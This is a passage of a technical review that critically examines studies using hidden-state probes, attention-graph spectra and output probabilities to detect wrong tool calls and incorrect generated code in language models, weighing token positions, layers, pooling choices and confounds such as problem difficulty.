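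The sampling figures also have problems. A precision of 1.00 means that the three samples never disagreed when the call under test was correct. This is hard to believe, because a model can easily write the right call once and a different one the next time. Healy and colleagues may have labeled the three samples as a group and counted the group as wrong if any of them was. At most one version of a call can match the reference, so any disagreement would then involve a wrong call, and precision would be perfect by construction. Noël and colleagues drew five samples per request on Glaive, and agreement gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.51 for four of the five models they tried it on. Their models and labels differ from those in the original, but the contrast suggests that the success of the sampling methods depended heavily on the setup.

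The figures also imply how many calls were wrong. A detector without false alarms makes mistakes only on the wrong calls it misses, so

share of wrong calls = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall)

For GPT-OSS-20B, this gives 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24 percent, in line with the 587 wrong calls out of 2,411. This agreement is the main reason to think the sampling rows describe only wrong calls. For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of 0.935 and recall of 0.733 give 0.065 / 0.267, again about 24 percent, but the share in the probe's own results is 43 percent. For Qwen-7B, the calculation gives about 11 percent instead of 17. For two of the three models, Healy and colleagues seem to have scored the probe and the sampling methods on different calls or with different labels.

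This could have an innocent explanation, such as a different mix of subjects. In a study of 1,000 Glaive calls per subject area, Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B got 21.7 percent of general calls wrong but 61.3 percent of finance calls. At those rates, a sample of general and finance calls would have 43 percent errors if 54 percent were finance calls, and 24 percent errors if about 7 percent were. The standard form for arguments may also differ. Two thirds of the errors that Yeats and colleagues found for this model on Glaive were wrong types, so a program that treats `"250"` and `250` as equal could count far fewer errors than one that doesn't. Either way, the accuracies of the probe and the sampling methods for Llama-3.1-8B are not directly comparable.

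### Ten ways of pooling

Removing the three positions one at a time would be the natural way to justify them. Healy and colleagues do include an ablation, an experiment that varies one part of a method to see how much it matters. It compares ten ways to turn a sequence's final-layer states into one input for the classifier. They ran it only on Qwen-7B and the online shopping requests, with 70 percent of the calls for training and 30 percent for testing. In the table, d is the size of one hidden state.

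| Input to the classifier | Size | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | d | 0.746 | 0.721 |
| Average and standard deviation | 2d | 0.745 | 0.719 |
| Average weighted by the length of each state | d | 0.744 | 0.719 |
| Last token | d | 0.744 | 0.720 |
| First token, last token and average | 3d | 0.743 | 0.719 |
| Average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum | 4d | 0.743 | 0.718 |
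| "CLS token" | d | 0.742 | 0.719 |
| Average, maximum, and first, middle and last tokens | 5d | 0.742 | 0.718 |
| Maximum of each number over all tokens | d | 0.741 | 0.717 |
| Minimum of each number over all tokens | d | 0.739 | 0.716 |

This list does not include the three-position feature, the function name alone or the arguments alone. The listed feature most similar to the three-position one combines the first token, the last token and the average. If the sequence were just the tool call, these would be the first sub-token of the name, the closing delimiter and an average that includes the name and brackets as well as the arguments. This combination is three times as large as the plain average but performs no better.

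The differences are too small to rank the methods. Suppose the test set had 600 calls, which is 30 percent of all the Qwen calls and so probably more than the shopping requests alone could supply. The best and worst accuracies would then be about four calls apart. With 100 wrong calls among the 600, an AUROC of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.03, six times the gap between the top and bottom rows. (Since every method faces the same calls, the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than this.)

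Healy and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that methods using the whole sequence consistently beat single tokens, which they take as a sign that the signal is spread through the generated text. The last token has the second-highest AUROC, and the two lowest belong to the maximum and minimum, which both use every token. Healy and colleagues recommend averaging over all tokens by default, as much for its simplicity as for its performance. That is reasonable when ten methods tie, but it means they recommend against the more elaborate feature that their method section introduces.

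The "CLS token" row is hard to interpret because Qwen has no CLS token. BERT and similar models place this special token at the start of a text, and their attention runs in both directions, so the state at CLS can summarise everything that follows. Qwen's attention is causal, so the state at the first position depends only on the token there. Code written for BERT would take the state at that position. If the sequence began with the prompt, the first token would be the same opening marker every time, so the state would be identical for every call and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5, not 0.719.

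So the row must refer to something else. It may be the first token of the model's response, which comes after the full request but before the arguments. The probe would then do as well before the model wrote any arguments as after the whole call, so it would be predicting errors from the request more than detecting them in the call. Or the row may refer to the last token, which often replaces CLS in causal models. It would then duplicate the "last token" row, and random variation in training could explain the small difference between them.

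All ten ways of combining the states give similar results in the table, which may be because the states in a call all depend on the same request. If hard requests cause most errors and every state reflects how hard the request is, the choice of combination could well make little difference. In a workshop poster, Healy and colleagues describe the ceiling on performance as apparently inherent to the model's representations. But the ablation covers one layer of one model in one subject area, so the ceiling could equally come from the final layer, the labels or the small number of calls. In the follow-up, Noël and colleagues read the same three positions at eight layers and got AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.97, although with different models and labels.

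### Which vectors the classifier received

Healy and colleagues also list the number of inputs to each classifier, and these numbers do not fit the formula for z.

| Model | Inputs listed for the classifier | Size of one hidden state | Size of three joined states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 3,584 | 3,584 | 10,752 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2,880 | 2,880 | 8,640 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 12,288 |

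In all three cases, the classifier's input is the size of one hidden state, not three. The optional matrix could explain this, if Healy and colleagues used it to compress the three joined states to the size of one. But they don't mention this step in their training setup or include the matrix in their list of trained parameters.

A simpler explanation is that they followed their own recommendation and gave the classifier the average over all tokens. This fits the results section, which mentions "final-layer feature extraction" but never the three positions. A third possibility is that they saved only one vector per call. The average, maximum, minimum, first and last of a single vector are identical, which would also explain why the ablation results vary so little. The published numbers are compatible with all three explanations.

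The poster leaves this unclear because it gives the three-position formula as the method but later recommends averaging over all tokens. If the classifiers did receive a single averaged vector, the 86 percent for GPT-OSS-20B is a result for that average, and the paper reports no result for the three-position feature it introduced.

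## Later tests on tool calls: more models, more layers, one position

In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Healy and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-4B. Each of the model's hidden states has 2,560 numbers, and the classifier took 7,680 inputs, which is three states joined together. The three-position feature from the final layer reached an AUROC of 0.856 on calls that Qwen3-4B wrote itself.

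The errors in this test are hard to detect because Ke and colleagues kept only calls that a program could parse and that used a suitable function. They counted a call as wrong if its argument values differed from the reference. The model answered each request 16 times, and all answers to a request went into the same part of the data split.

They also tested their own detector, which averages the activity of 330 selected neurons over the whole call. It did better than the three-position feature when the three datasets were pooled, but the ranking changes within individual datasets.

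| Source of the requests | Share of calls that were wrong | Three positions, final layer | 330 neurons, whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive | 10% | 0.869 | 0.905 |
| xLAM | 37% | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| ToolACE | 49% | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| All three pooled | 29% | 0.856 | 0.886 |

The three-position feature scores higher on two of the three datasets but lower overall, because the pooled AUROC also compares calls from different datasets. A detector can rank many of those pairs correctly by distinguishing ToolACE requests, which go wrong more often, from Glaive requests. Based on the error counts, a detector that used only the dataset label would already score about 0.71. Ke and colleagues left BFCL out of the pool for this reason, since only 3.5 percent of its calls were wrong.

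They also trained probes on single layers. For wrong arguments, the AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.89 at all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, so the final layer was about as good as any other. The mix of datasets may have flattened this curve, because a probe could identify which dataset a request came from at almost any layer.

### Three positions at eight layers

Noël and colleagues read the hidden states at the three positions in eight evenly spaced layers. They tested seven models on 750 to 1,000 Glaive requests each, and three of those models on 500 BFCL requests. The brackets contain 95 percent intervals.

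| Model | AUROC on Glaive | AUROC on BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 [0.873, 0.963] | |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 [0.935, 0.990] | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 [0.908, 0.980] | 0.898 [0.750, 1.000] |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.948 [0.909, 0.982] | 0.800 [0.626, 0.945] |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.969 [0.934, 0.999] | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 [0.778, 0.911] | 0.679 [0.538, 0.828] |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 [0.824, 0.933] | |

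All the Glaive results are far better than guessing, so the feature works for models from several companies. Reporting them to three decimals overstates their precision, because each test set had only 113 to 150 calls. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier received 8 × 3 × 4,096 = 98,304 numbers per call. Its first layer had about 50 million weights, and it was trained on at most 700 calls. In a second experiment with about 437 requests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.916 instead of 0.848, which Noël and colleagues attribute to the smaller sample.

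Some of the errors may have been easy for the probe to detect. Noël and colleagues label an answer as wrong if their program cannot parse it, and this includes answers without a tool call. Like Healy and colleagues, they don't explain which hidden states they used for those answers. If the code fell back on a default position, the probe could have recognised them from that position alone.

The data split used by Noël and colleagues may also be weaker than they describe. To keep each template on one side of the split, they group requests by a hash of the reference call, a short code computed from its text. This keeps identical calls together. But unless they removed the argument values before hashing, which they do not mention, `convert_currency` calls with amounts of 250 and 300 get different hashes, so one can end up in training and the other in testing.

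On BFCL, they used the "multiple" and "parallel" categories and the category that combines them. They present the results as showing that detectors trained on single calls carry over to requests with two to four calls. However, requests in the "multiple" category need only one call. The wide intervals also fit a test set of 75 calls (15 percent of 500) better than one of 500, unless errors were very rare. So they may have trained new detectors on BFCL, in which case the results don't show that the original detectors carry over. They also don't say which call's function name and closing delimiter the probe read when an answer contained several calls.

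These results cannot rank the three positions, because the classifier always received all 24 vectors, one for each position at each of the eight layers. An AUROC of 0.95 could come almost entirely from the closing delimiter at one middle layer, or from signs of a difficult request that are present in all 24 vectors. To compare the positions, Noël and colleagues would have had to train a separate classifier for each one on the same calls, then check how much a second position adds to the best one. The results also show that a probe works well when it uses all eight layers, but not whether it needs the final one.

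### Attention graphs

The purpose of the study was to compare the hidden-state probe with a detector that uses only attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. Noël and colleagues average these weights over all heads, which yields a matrix A with one row and one column per token. They then treat the tokens as points in a network and the weights as the strength of the links between them:

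W = (A + Aᵀ) / 2, L = D − W

The first step gives each pair of tokens a single link, regardless of which one attends to the other. The diagonal matrix D holds each token's total link strength. L is the graph Laplacian, and its eigenvalues indicate how well connected the network is. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, called the Fiedler value, is also 0 if the network splits into separate parts, and it grows as the links between the parts get stronger.

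If four tokens form two pairs, with a link of strength 0.4 within each pair and four links of strength 0.05 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the Fiedler value is 0.2. If all six links instead have strength 1/6, each token's total link strength stays the same, but the Fiedler value rises to 0.67. The detector is based on the idea that attention breaks into poorly connected parts when a model writes a wrong call.

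Noël and colleagues compute five numbers per layer: the Fiedler value, the sum of the eigenvalues, and three measures of how evenly the eigenvalues are spread and how much a signal varies across the network. They build two detectors from these numbers. The layerwise detector feeds all of them, 160 for a model with 32 layers, into a series of small decision trees. The trend detector summarises how each number changes from layer to layer, for example by its average and slope, and applies logistic regression to the summaries.

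Other researchers had already used such graphs. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues trained a probe on their largest eigenvalues. Noël had reported that a single measure at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B caught 213 of 217 wrong tool calls, and described such measures as near-perfect detectors. A high catch rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known. In the later study, the best single measure reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.87 in five models, and choosing that measure requires labeled calls.

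The next table compares the trained detectors on Glaive. The last column is a weighted average of a graph score and the hidden-state score.

| Model | Hidden states, three positions | Graph, layerwise | Graph, trends | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.967 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.947 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
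| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 | 0.964 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.868 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 | 0.913 |

Noël and colleagues conclude that the best detector depends on the size of the model. They recommend the layerwise graph detector for models of up to 3 billion parameters and from 14 billion upwards, and the trend detector at 8 billion. But in their table, the hidden-state probe scores higher in three of the four models up to 3 billion. In every row, the gap between the best and second-best of the three separate detectors is under 0.05, which is less than the change in the hidden-state score for Llama-3.1-8B between two samples of requests. The results still show that attention weights carry about as much information about errors as the hidden states at the three positions do.

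The trend detector fails on Phi-4 Mini, where the interval for its score runs from 0.327 to 0.543 and is compatible with guessing. Noël and colleagues attribute the failure to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. They argue that shared keys make rows of the attention matrix identical, which makes the Laplacian rank-deficient. But their three Llama models also use grouped-query attention, and the trend detector scores between 0.856 and 0.896 on them. Even when heads share keys, they have their own queries, so their attention weights differ. The rows of the averaged matrix also belong to tokens, not heads, and every graph Laplacian is rank-deficient because its smallest eigenvalue is 0. Something else about Phi-4 Mini, or about the code that processed it, must explain the failure.

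To merge the two signals, Noël and colleagues compute

merged score = α × graph score + (1 − α) × hidden-state score

and choose α from 41 values on the validation set. For the five smallest models, the chosen α was 0.10 or less, so the merged score was almost entirely the hidden-state score. The largest gain on Glaive over the better single detector was 0.004. On BFCL, merging raised the AUROC for Qwen-2.5-3B from 0.800 to 0.838, but with intervals about 0.3 wide this could easily be chance.

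They explain this by saying that both signals reveal the same errors. They report that 0 to 7 percent of the wrong test calls were caught only by the hidden-state probe, and 14 to 31 percent only by the layerwise detector. These percentages depend on each detector's threshold. They also trained classifiers on both sets of features together, without a reliable gain. This second test is weak because the classifiers had around 100,000 inputs from the hidden states but were trained on the validation set, which has at most 150 calls.

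### Output probabilities as a baseline

A probe is only worth using if it detects errors better than the model's output probabilities do. Noël and colleagues report scores of 0.51 to 0.62 for such simple signals across seven models, but their table covers five models and includes higher values. The log-probability of the call scored 0.67 for Gemma 4 2B. It scored 0.66 for Phi-4, but only when reversed, so that more confident calls counted as more suspicious. Agreement between five samples scored 0.82 for Gemma, also when reversed, because the model was usually wrong when its samples agreed. This signal is strong, but a user would need labeled calls to learn whether agreement indicates a correct or an incorrect call.

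Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, got better results from output probabilities. They tested eight models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 Python requests from BFCL. They left out calls that did not parse, and scored each remaining call by adding up the negative log-probabilities of its tokens:

u = −[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T]

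This sum had an average AUROC of 0.76, and methods that compared ten samples did no better. The models gave their tokens an average probability of 0.97, and most of the remaining uncertainty was in a few tokens per call.

In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B had to look up the value of a sculpture and added an argument, `year=1882`, that the reference did not contain. The word `year` was among the least certain tokens in the answer. The hidden state that selected it is one token earlier, inside the arguments. Another uncertain token was harmless because the uncertainty was only between two kinds of quotation mark.

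This led Ye and colleagues to try counting only the tokens that determine the call's content or structure: the start of the function name, the argument names and values, and the punctuation that ends an argument or a call. These tokens roughly match the three positions, but the method uses their probabilities instead of their hidden states. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but a statistical test across models found no systematic advantage. Selecting these tokens instead of using the whole call therefore makes little difference, at least for output probabilities.

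### One token at every fifth layer

Yeats and colleagues used the simplest design, a linear probe trained on the last token of the call, separately at every fifth layer. They ran 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on the 750 BFCL items and dropped four, including Llama-3.1-8B, that got about a fifth or more of the calls wrong. The remaining 14 were nine models of about 8 billion parameters, four of 70 billion, and Phi-4 with 14 billion.

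The probe's AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers for most models, and it peaked in the middle to late layers. It averaged about 0.06 higher for the 70B models than for the 8B models. Tool-call accuracy doesn't explain this difference well, since it had almost no correlation with AUROC among the 8B models (R² = 0.005).

Yeats and colleagues infer that the final layer may not be the best choice. Their measurements include the final layer for the 70B models, which have 80 layers, but stop at layer 30 for 8B models with 32 layers. The peak is also broad. For Qwen3-8B, for example, the test set of 225 calls contained about 25 wrong ones, so a single AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the averages over several models are more trustworthy than any one curve.

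For comparison, they used perplexity, which turns the average log-probability of the tokens into a score:

perplexity = exp(−[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T] / T)

Perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.62 for the 8B models and 0.80 for the 70B models. The standard deviation among the 8B models was 0.22, so it worked well for some and did no better than chance, or worse, for others. At 70B, its average is close enough to the probes' that the choice of baseline matters. Ye and colleagues found that when they mixed several kinds of request, the average log-probability scored 0.71 and the sum scored 0.76. A stronger baseline might therefore have narrowed the gap between perplexity and the probes.

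On the BFCL items, the probe could also predict errors by recognizing the programming language, because the models do well on Python and badly on Java and JavaScript. Yeats and colleagues report accuracies for Qwen3-8B that show this gap.

| Requests | Wrong calls | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Python (600) | 25 | 575 |
| Java and JavaScript (150) | 59 | 91 |

A detector that used only the programming language would always rank a wrong Java call above a correct Python call, and would tie whenever both calls were in the same group. Its AUROC would be 0.78. The same calculation for all 14 models gives values from 0.68 to 0.79, with an average of 0.72 at 8B and 0.74 at 70B. The last token's state could easily contain the language, because the function descriptions make it obvious. The probes score higher than this, but much of their gain over 0.5 could come from recognising the language.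 A comparison within Python alone would show how much.

The kinds of error a model makes also matter when comparing probe scores. Among the 8B models, Yeats and colleagues found that probes scored about 0.05 higher on models with general instruction training than on those trained specifically for tool calls. They then compared two models built on the same base. Probes scored 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they brought back for this test, but only 0.72 to 0.83 on the tool-trained Hermes-3. However, nearly four in five of the Llama model's errors were arguments of the wrong type, compared with fewer than one in three for Hermes-3. The Llama probe may simply have had easier errors to detect, and a schema check can catch wrong types without any training.

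### Unfamiliar errors and unfamiliar requests

If a probe has learned something general about wrong calls, it should also detect kinds of error that were missing from its training data. To test this, Yeats and colleagues divided the errors into two groups, trained probes on one and tested them on the other. One group contained wrong values, missing arguments and malformed calls, and the other contained unneeded calls, invented names and wrong types. In both directions, many models scored above 0.75, and the 70B models scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the smaller ones. A second way of dividing the errors gave similar results.

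Both groups have broad descriptions, but each contains mostly one kind of error. For Qwen3-8B, 41 of the 43 errors in the first group were wrong values, and 31 of the 41 in the second were wrong types. The test therefore mainly measured transfer from one kind of bad argument to another. If both kinds are more common in Java and JavaScript, a probe that recognises the language would also pass. The results are weak evidence about transfer to an unsuitable tool or an unneeded call, because there were so few of either.

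Yeats and colleagues used five 8B models and the 35,781 Glaive requests to study plausible wrong values, which a schema check misses. The requests all use Python, so the probes could not rely on differences in programming language to detect errors. Probes scored between 0.92 and 0.98, slightly lower for wrong values alone than for all errors together.

These scores dropped sharply when the requests came from a different dataset. A probe trained on wrong values in Glaive and tested on BFCL, or the reverse, reached 0.70 to 0.75 at best. The best layers were 50 to 60 percent of the way through the model and scored about 0.10 higher than the earliest ones. This is better evidence for the middle layers than the BFCL curve, since a probe cannot rely on which functions or templates tend to cause errors in one dataset. The drop also means that much of what the probes learned on Glaive was specific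 to Glaive. A company with its own private tools would probably see scores closer to these lower ones unless it trained a probe on its own calls.

Yeats and colleagues also measured false alarms on BFCL. With the threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of wrong calls, the probes flagged about 34 percent of the correct ones for 70B models and 50 to 60 percent for 8B models. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, the 70B probe would catch 90 of them and raise 306 false alarms, so about one alarm in four would be right. At a false-alarm rate of 55 percent, the 8B probe would raise 495 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in six would be right. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes little compute, but it would be hard to accept if a person had to review every alarm.

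### The last token of the prompt

Other studies probe a hidden state from before the call, where a probe can only predict an error. Qi and colleagues studied conflicts between the names a model usually uses and those in the tools it is given. They first had models write calls without a tool list to find each model's usual tool names. They then wrote prompts in which the correct tool had a different name or different argument names, and trained probes on the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer to detect these conflicts.

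Within the conflicting prompts, the probe's score also predicted errors. The AUROC for a wrong tool was 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.81 for Qwen-3.5-9B. For invented argument names, it was 0.75 and 0.74. Among the fifth of prompts with the lowest scores, Llama chose a wrong tool 20 percent of the time, and among the fifth with the highest scores, 81 percent of the time. The best layers were between 19 and 23 of 32. Tool choice comes right after this position while the arguments come later, so the difference between the two kinds of error is what causal attention would lead one to expect. (The probes learned to detect conflicts, not errors, so a probe trained directly on errors might do better on both.)

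Ke and colleagues likewise used the last prompt token to predict unneeded and missing calls, with AUROCs from 0.90 to 1.00 across six models. These scores are not comparable with the 0.86 to 0.90 that their detector reached for wrong arguments. For the decision to call a tool, they kept only prompts where the model made the same choice in all eight attempts, which removes the borderline cases. For Qwen3-4B, the signals for unneeded and missing calls were strongest in the later layers, while the signal for wrong arguments varied little across layers.

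Ke and colleagues also tested When2Tool, a probe from earlier work, on wrong arguments. It reads all 36 layers and scored 0.869, slightly above the three-position feature. When2Tool was designed to read the last prompt token, and they do not say whether they moved it for this test. If they left it there, a state from before the call predicted argument errors as well as the states at three positions inside the call did, and most of the signal would be about the request.

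The prompt position did much worse in the agent tasks of Bhandari and Lingthep, who read only the final layer. When the agent was not under attack, their probe scored 0.62 to 0.70 across three models. The average entropy of the call's tokens, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, scored 0.72 to 0.80 on the same steps. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The probes also had very little training data. There were only 1,027 training steps for all three models together, and Bhandari and Lingthep divided these further by training a separate probe for most steps of a task. The low scores could therefore be due to the position, the final layer or the lack of data.

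### Comparing the designs

The three main studies of states inside the call differ in almost every choice that could affect the score.

| | Ke and colleagues, three-position rerun | Noël and colleagues | Yeats and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | all three, joined | all three, joined | last token only |
| Layers | final | eight, joined | every fifth, separately |
| Classifier | small neural network | small neural network | logistic regression |
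| What counts as wrong | argument values that differ from the reference | any mismatch with the reference, or an answer that does not parse | any of six types of error |
| What stays together in the data split | answers to the same request | identical reference calls | nothing, but both parts have the same share of errors |
| Share of wrong calls | 10% to 49%, depending on the dataset | not reported | 9% to 16% on BFCL, 5% to 28% on Glaive |
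| Left out | BFCL, calls that do not parse | no models | four models with many errors, for most BFCL results |

Two of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on Glaive, and their results show why one cannot compare positions across papers. Noël and colleagues scored 0.848 with three positions at eight layers, while Yeats and colleagues scored at least 0.92 with one token at one layer. Any of three differences in the data could account for the gap, so it is not evidence that adding the function name and the arguments lowers the score. Yeats and colleagues had about 25,000 training calls if they used the same 70 percent share as on BFCL, and Noël and colleagues had at most 700. Two thirds of the errors in the larger dataset were wrong types, and near-identical requests could appear in both its training and test sets.

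Yeats and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare token positions. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained separate probes on the function name, the arguments and the closing delimiter of the same tool calls.

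## Generated code: four positions compared in the final layer

Researchers have compared positions directly in programs that language models write. Like a tool call, a program follows a strict syntax, can be ruined by one wrong token, and has a clear start and end, because chat models usually put code between two marker lines. Software can also check it by running it on test inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. The first code token sits roughly where the function name does in a tool call, and the last code token roughly where the closing delimiter does.

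The most direct comparison is Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). Klassert used hidden states from only the final layer and varied the position. Four open models wrote ten answers to each of 1,055 competitive-programming problems from LiveCodeBench and each of 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, where programs must call functions from Python libraries such as pandas. An answer counted as correct if it passed every test, and LiveCodeBench has about 17 tests per problem. Klassert dropped answers without a usable program and kept all answers to a problem in the same part of the data split.

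The four positions are the first and last tokens of the whole answer, which may fall in prose, and the first and last tokens of the code inside it. The classifier was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. At the last code token, small neural networks came within 0.02 of XGBoost's AUROC for every model.

| Benchmark | Position | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron 3 Nano | Olmo 3.1 32B |
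|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | First token of the answer | 0.863 | 0.780 | 0.798 | 0.817 |
| LiveCodeBench | First code token | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.843 |
| LiveCodeBench | Last code token | 0.903 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.854 |
| LiveCodeBench | Last token of the answer | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| BigCodeBench | First token of the answer | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.608 | 0.629 |
| BigCodeBench | First code token | 0.593 | 0.605 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
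| BigCodeBench | Last code token | 0.684 | 0.637 | 0.638 | 0.731 |
| BigCodeBench | Last token of the answer | 0.675 | 0.653 | 0.641 | 0.725 |

On LiveCodeBench, the last code token scored highest for all four models. It led the last token of the answer by 0.002 to 0.029, and the first code token by between 0.001 (GPT-OSS-20B) and 0.062 (Nemotron). For Qwen3-Coder, the test set had about 1,900 answers to about 211 problems. An AUROC of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.007 if the answers were independent, and about 0.02 if the ten answers to each problem counted as one. Most of the gaps between neighbouring rows for a single model could therefore be due to chance. The evidence that late positions beat the first token is stronger, because the result holds for all four models.

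BigCodeBench is much harder for the probes. The late positions still score about 0.05 higher than the early ones on average, but neither late position is consistently better than the other. The table's figures are for short instructions. With longer prompts that included worked examples, the scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.72.

### High scores before the code

For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the answer scored 0.863, nine tenths of the way from guessing to the best result, although the model had not yet written any code. If all ten answers to a problem begin with the same token, their hidden states at that token are identical, so the probe can succeed only by telling problems apart.

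A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting only whether a problem is hard. Suppose a model solves easy problems in 90 percent of attempts and hard ones in 20 percent, and the test set has 100 answers to easy problems and 100 to hard ones. A probe that gives one score to every answer to an easy problem and a lower score to every answer to a hard one has an AUROC of 0.85, although it can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong answer to the same problem.

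Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, moved the probe back to the last token of the prompt. The probe reached 0.88 on 444 LiveCodeBench problems, with one answer each from Qwen3-4B, and most of that score remained after a correction for prompt length. Di Cicco tried only the top eight of 36 layers, and the choice among them hardly mattered. In cross-validation, all eight scored between 0.873 and 0.878, with the final layer tied for last.

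Predictors that use late positions may also rely on problem difficulty. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, studied predictors that mostly work from a finished program. These predictors transferred between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench largely by identifying problems the model tends to fail, and they had limited ability to rank different answers to the same problem.

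Every position can reflect how hard the problem is, so an AUROC pooled across problems understates the differences between positions. Ranking the ten answers to a single problem would be a better test. The first token's AUROC should then be close to 0.5, and any advantage of the last code token would have to come from the code itself. Klassert's thesis contains the data for this test but gives only pooled scores.

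### Joining and averaging

Klassert also joined pairs of states end to end, as Healy and colleagues do with three states. One pair came from the first and last code tokens, which is the closest match in the literature to joining the function-name and closing-delimiter states. Across four models, each tested on LiveCodeBench and two styles of BigCodeBench prompt, adding the first token's state to the last token's raised the AUROC in six of the 12 comparisons and lowered it in the other six. The changes ranged from −0.022 to +0.023 and averaged less than 0.001.

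The other pair, the first and last tokens of the whole answer, also did better than the last token alone in six cases and worse in six, and averaged about 0.003 lower. On LiveCodeBench, the better of the two pairs did beat the best single position for every model, but only by 0.001 to 0.008.

These results make sense if the early state mainly reflects the difficulty of the problem. A late state can reflect that too, because the model can still attend to the prompt at the end of the program. Adding the early state would then give the classifier little new information and more features to overfit.

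The thesis has no counterpart to the averaged argument span, but *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging with the last token in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received a task together with a finished program. The paper's simplest method subtracts the average hidden state of wrong programs from that of correct ones to get a direction, then scores a new program by how far its state lies along that direction. The test was to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

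On BigCodeBench with a plain prompt, averaging the hidden states over the program picked the correct program in 71 to 77 percent of tasks, depending on the model. For OpenCoder, the average reached 75 percent and the last token 49 percent. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the last token did better than the average. Mistral, for example, reached 65 percent with the last token and 50 percent with the average. Across all settings in which the direction came from the same benchmark as the test, the choice between last token and average explained less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy by itself, but 12 percent in combination with the benchmark.

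The large gain on BigCodeBench may partly reflect differences in style rather than correctness. In the pairs that define the direction, the correct program is the benchmark's own solution, while a language model wrote the wrong one. An average over every token is well suited to picking up such stylistic differences. Ribeiro and colleagues suspected a similar problem and built pairs that differ only in a small bug. On BigCodeBench, a direction from these pairs separated similar pairs well but did not carry over to choosing among the benchmark's candidate programs.

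### Whole sequences and uncertain tokens

Klassert tested an LSTM classifier, which reads every state in order and carries a memory forward. On LiveCodeBench, it scored below the best single token for all four models, by 0.010 to 0.106. Its input included the last code token, whose state did best alone, so in principle it should have done at least as well. The lower scores must therefore come from the difficulty of training it. Nemotron, which had the largest drop, had only about 400 wrong programs in its training set.

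On BigCodeBench, an LSTM that read only the states at line breaks and at the final token beat the best single token by 0.005 to 0.027 for three of the four models. The gains are small, but states inside the program may add useful information when the code consists largely of library calls.

Another variant kept only tokens in a chosen range of uncertainty. Klassert measured this by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, divided by its largest possible value:

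u = −(1 / log V) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

V is the size of the vocabulary, and u is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when every token is equally likely. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, keeping tokens with u of at least 0.66 gave an AUROC of 0.877, and keeping those with u up to 0.33 gave 0.896. No filter beat the best single token, which scored 0.903.

Klassert suggests that low-entropy tokens may carry stable structural signals. A simpler explanation for the low-entropy filter scoring about the same as the unfiltered LSTM (0.890) is that it probably kept nearly the whole program. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the formula makes u = 0.33 as uncertain as an even choice among about 50 tokens, and u = 0.66 as uncertain as an even choice among about 2,600. Models are rarely that unsure when they write code, so the high-entropy filter probably kept very little. A fair test of whether uncertain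 tokens are more informative would need much lower thresholds.

### Random positions

Klassert next trained probes on one randomly chosen token per program. A parameter set how far from the end of the answer this token could be. At 0.1 percent, the token was nearly always the last one, and at 100 percent it could be anywhere from the start of the code onwards. The test used new random draws. These are the AUROCs on LiveCodeBench.

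| Share of the text to draw from, counted from the end | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron 3 Nano | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
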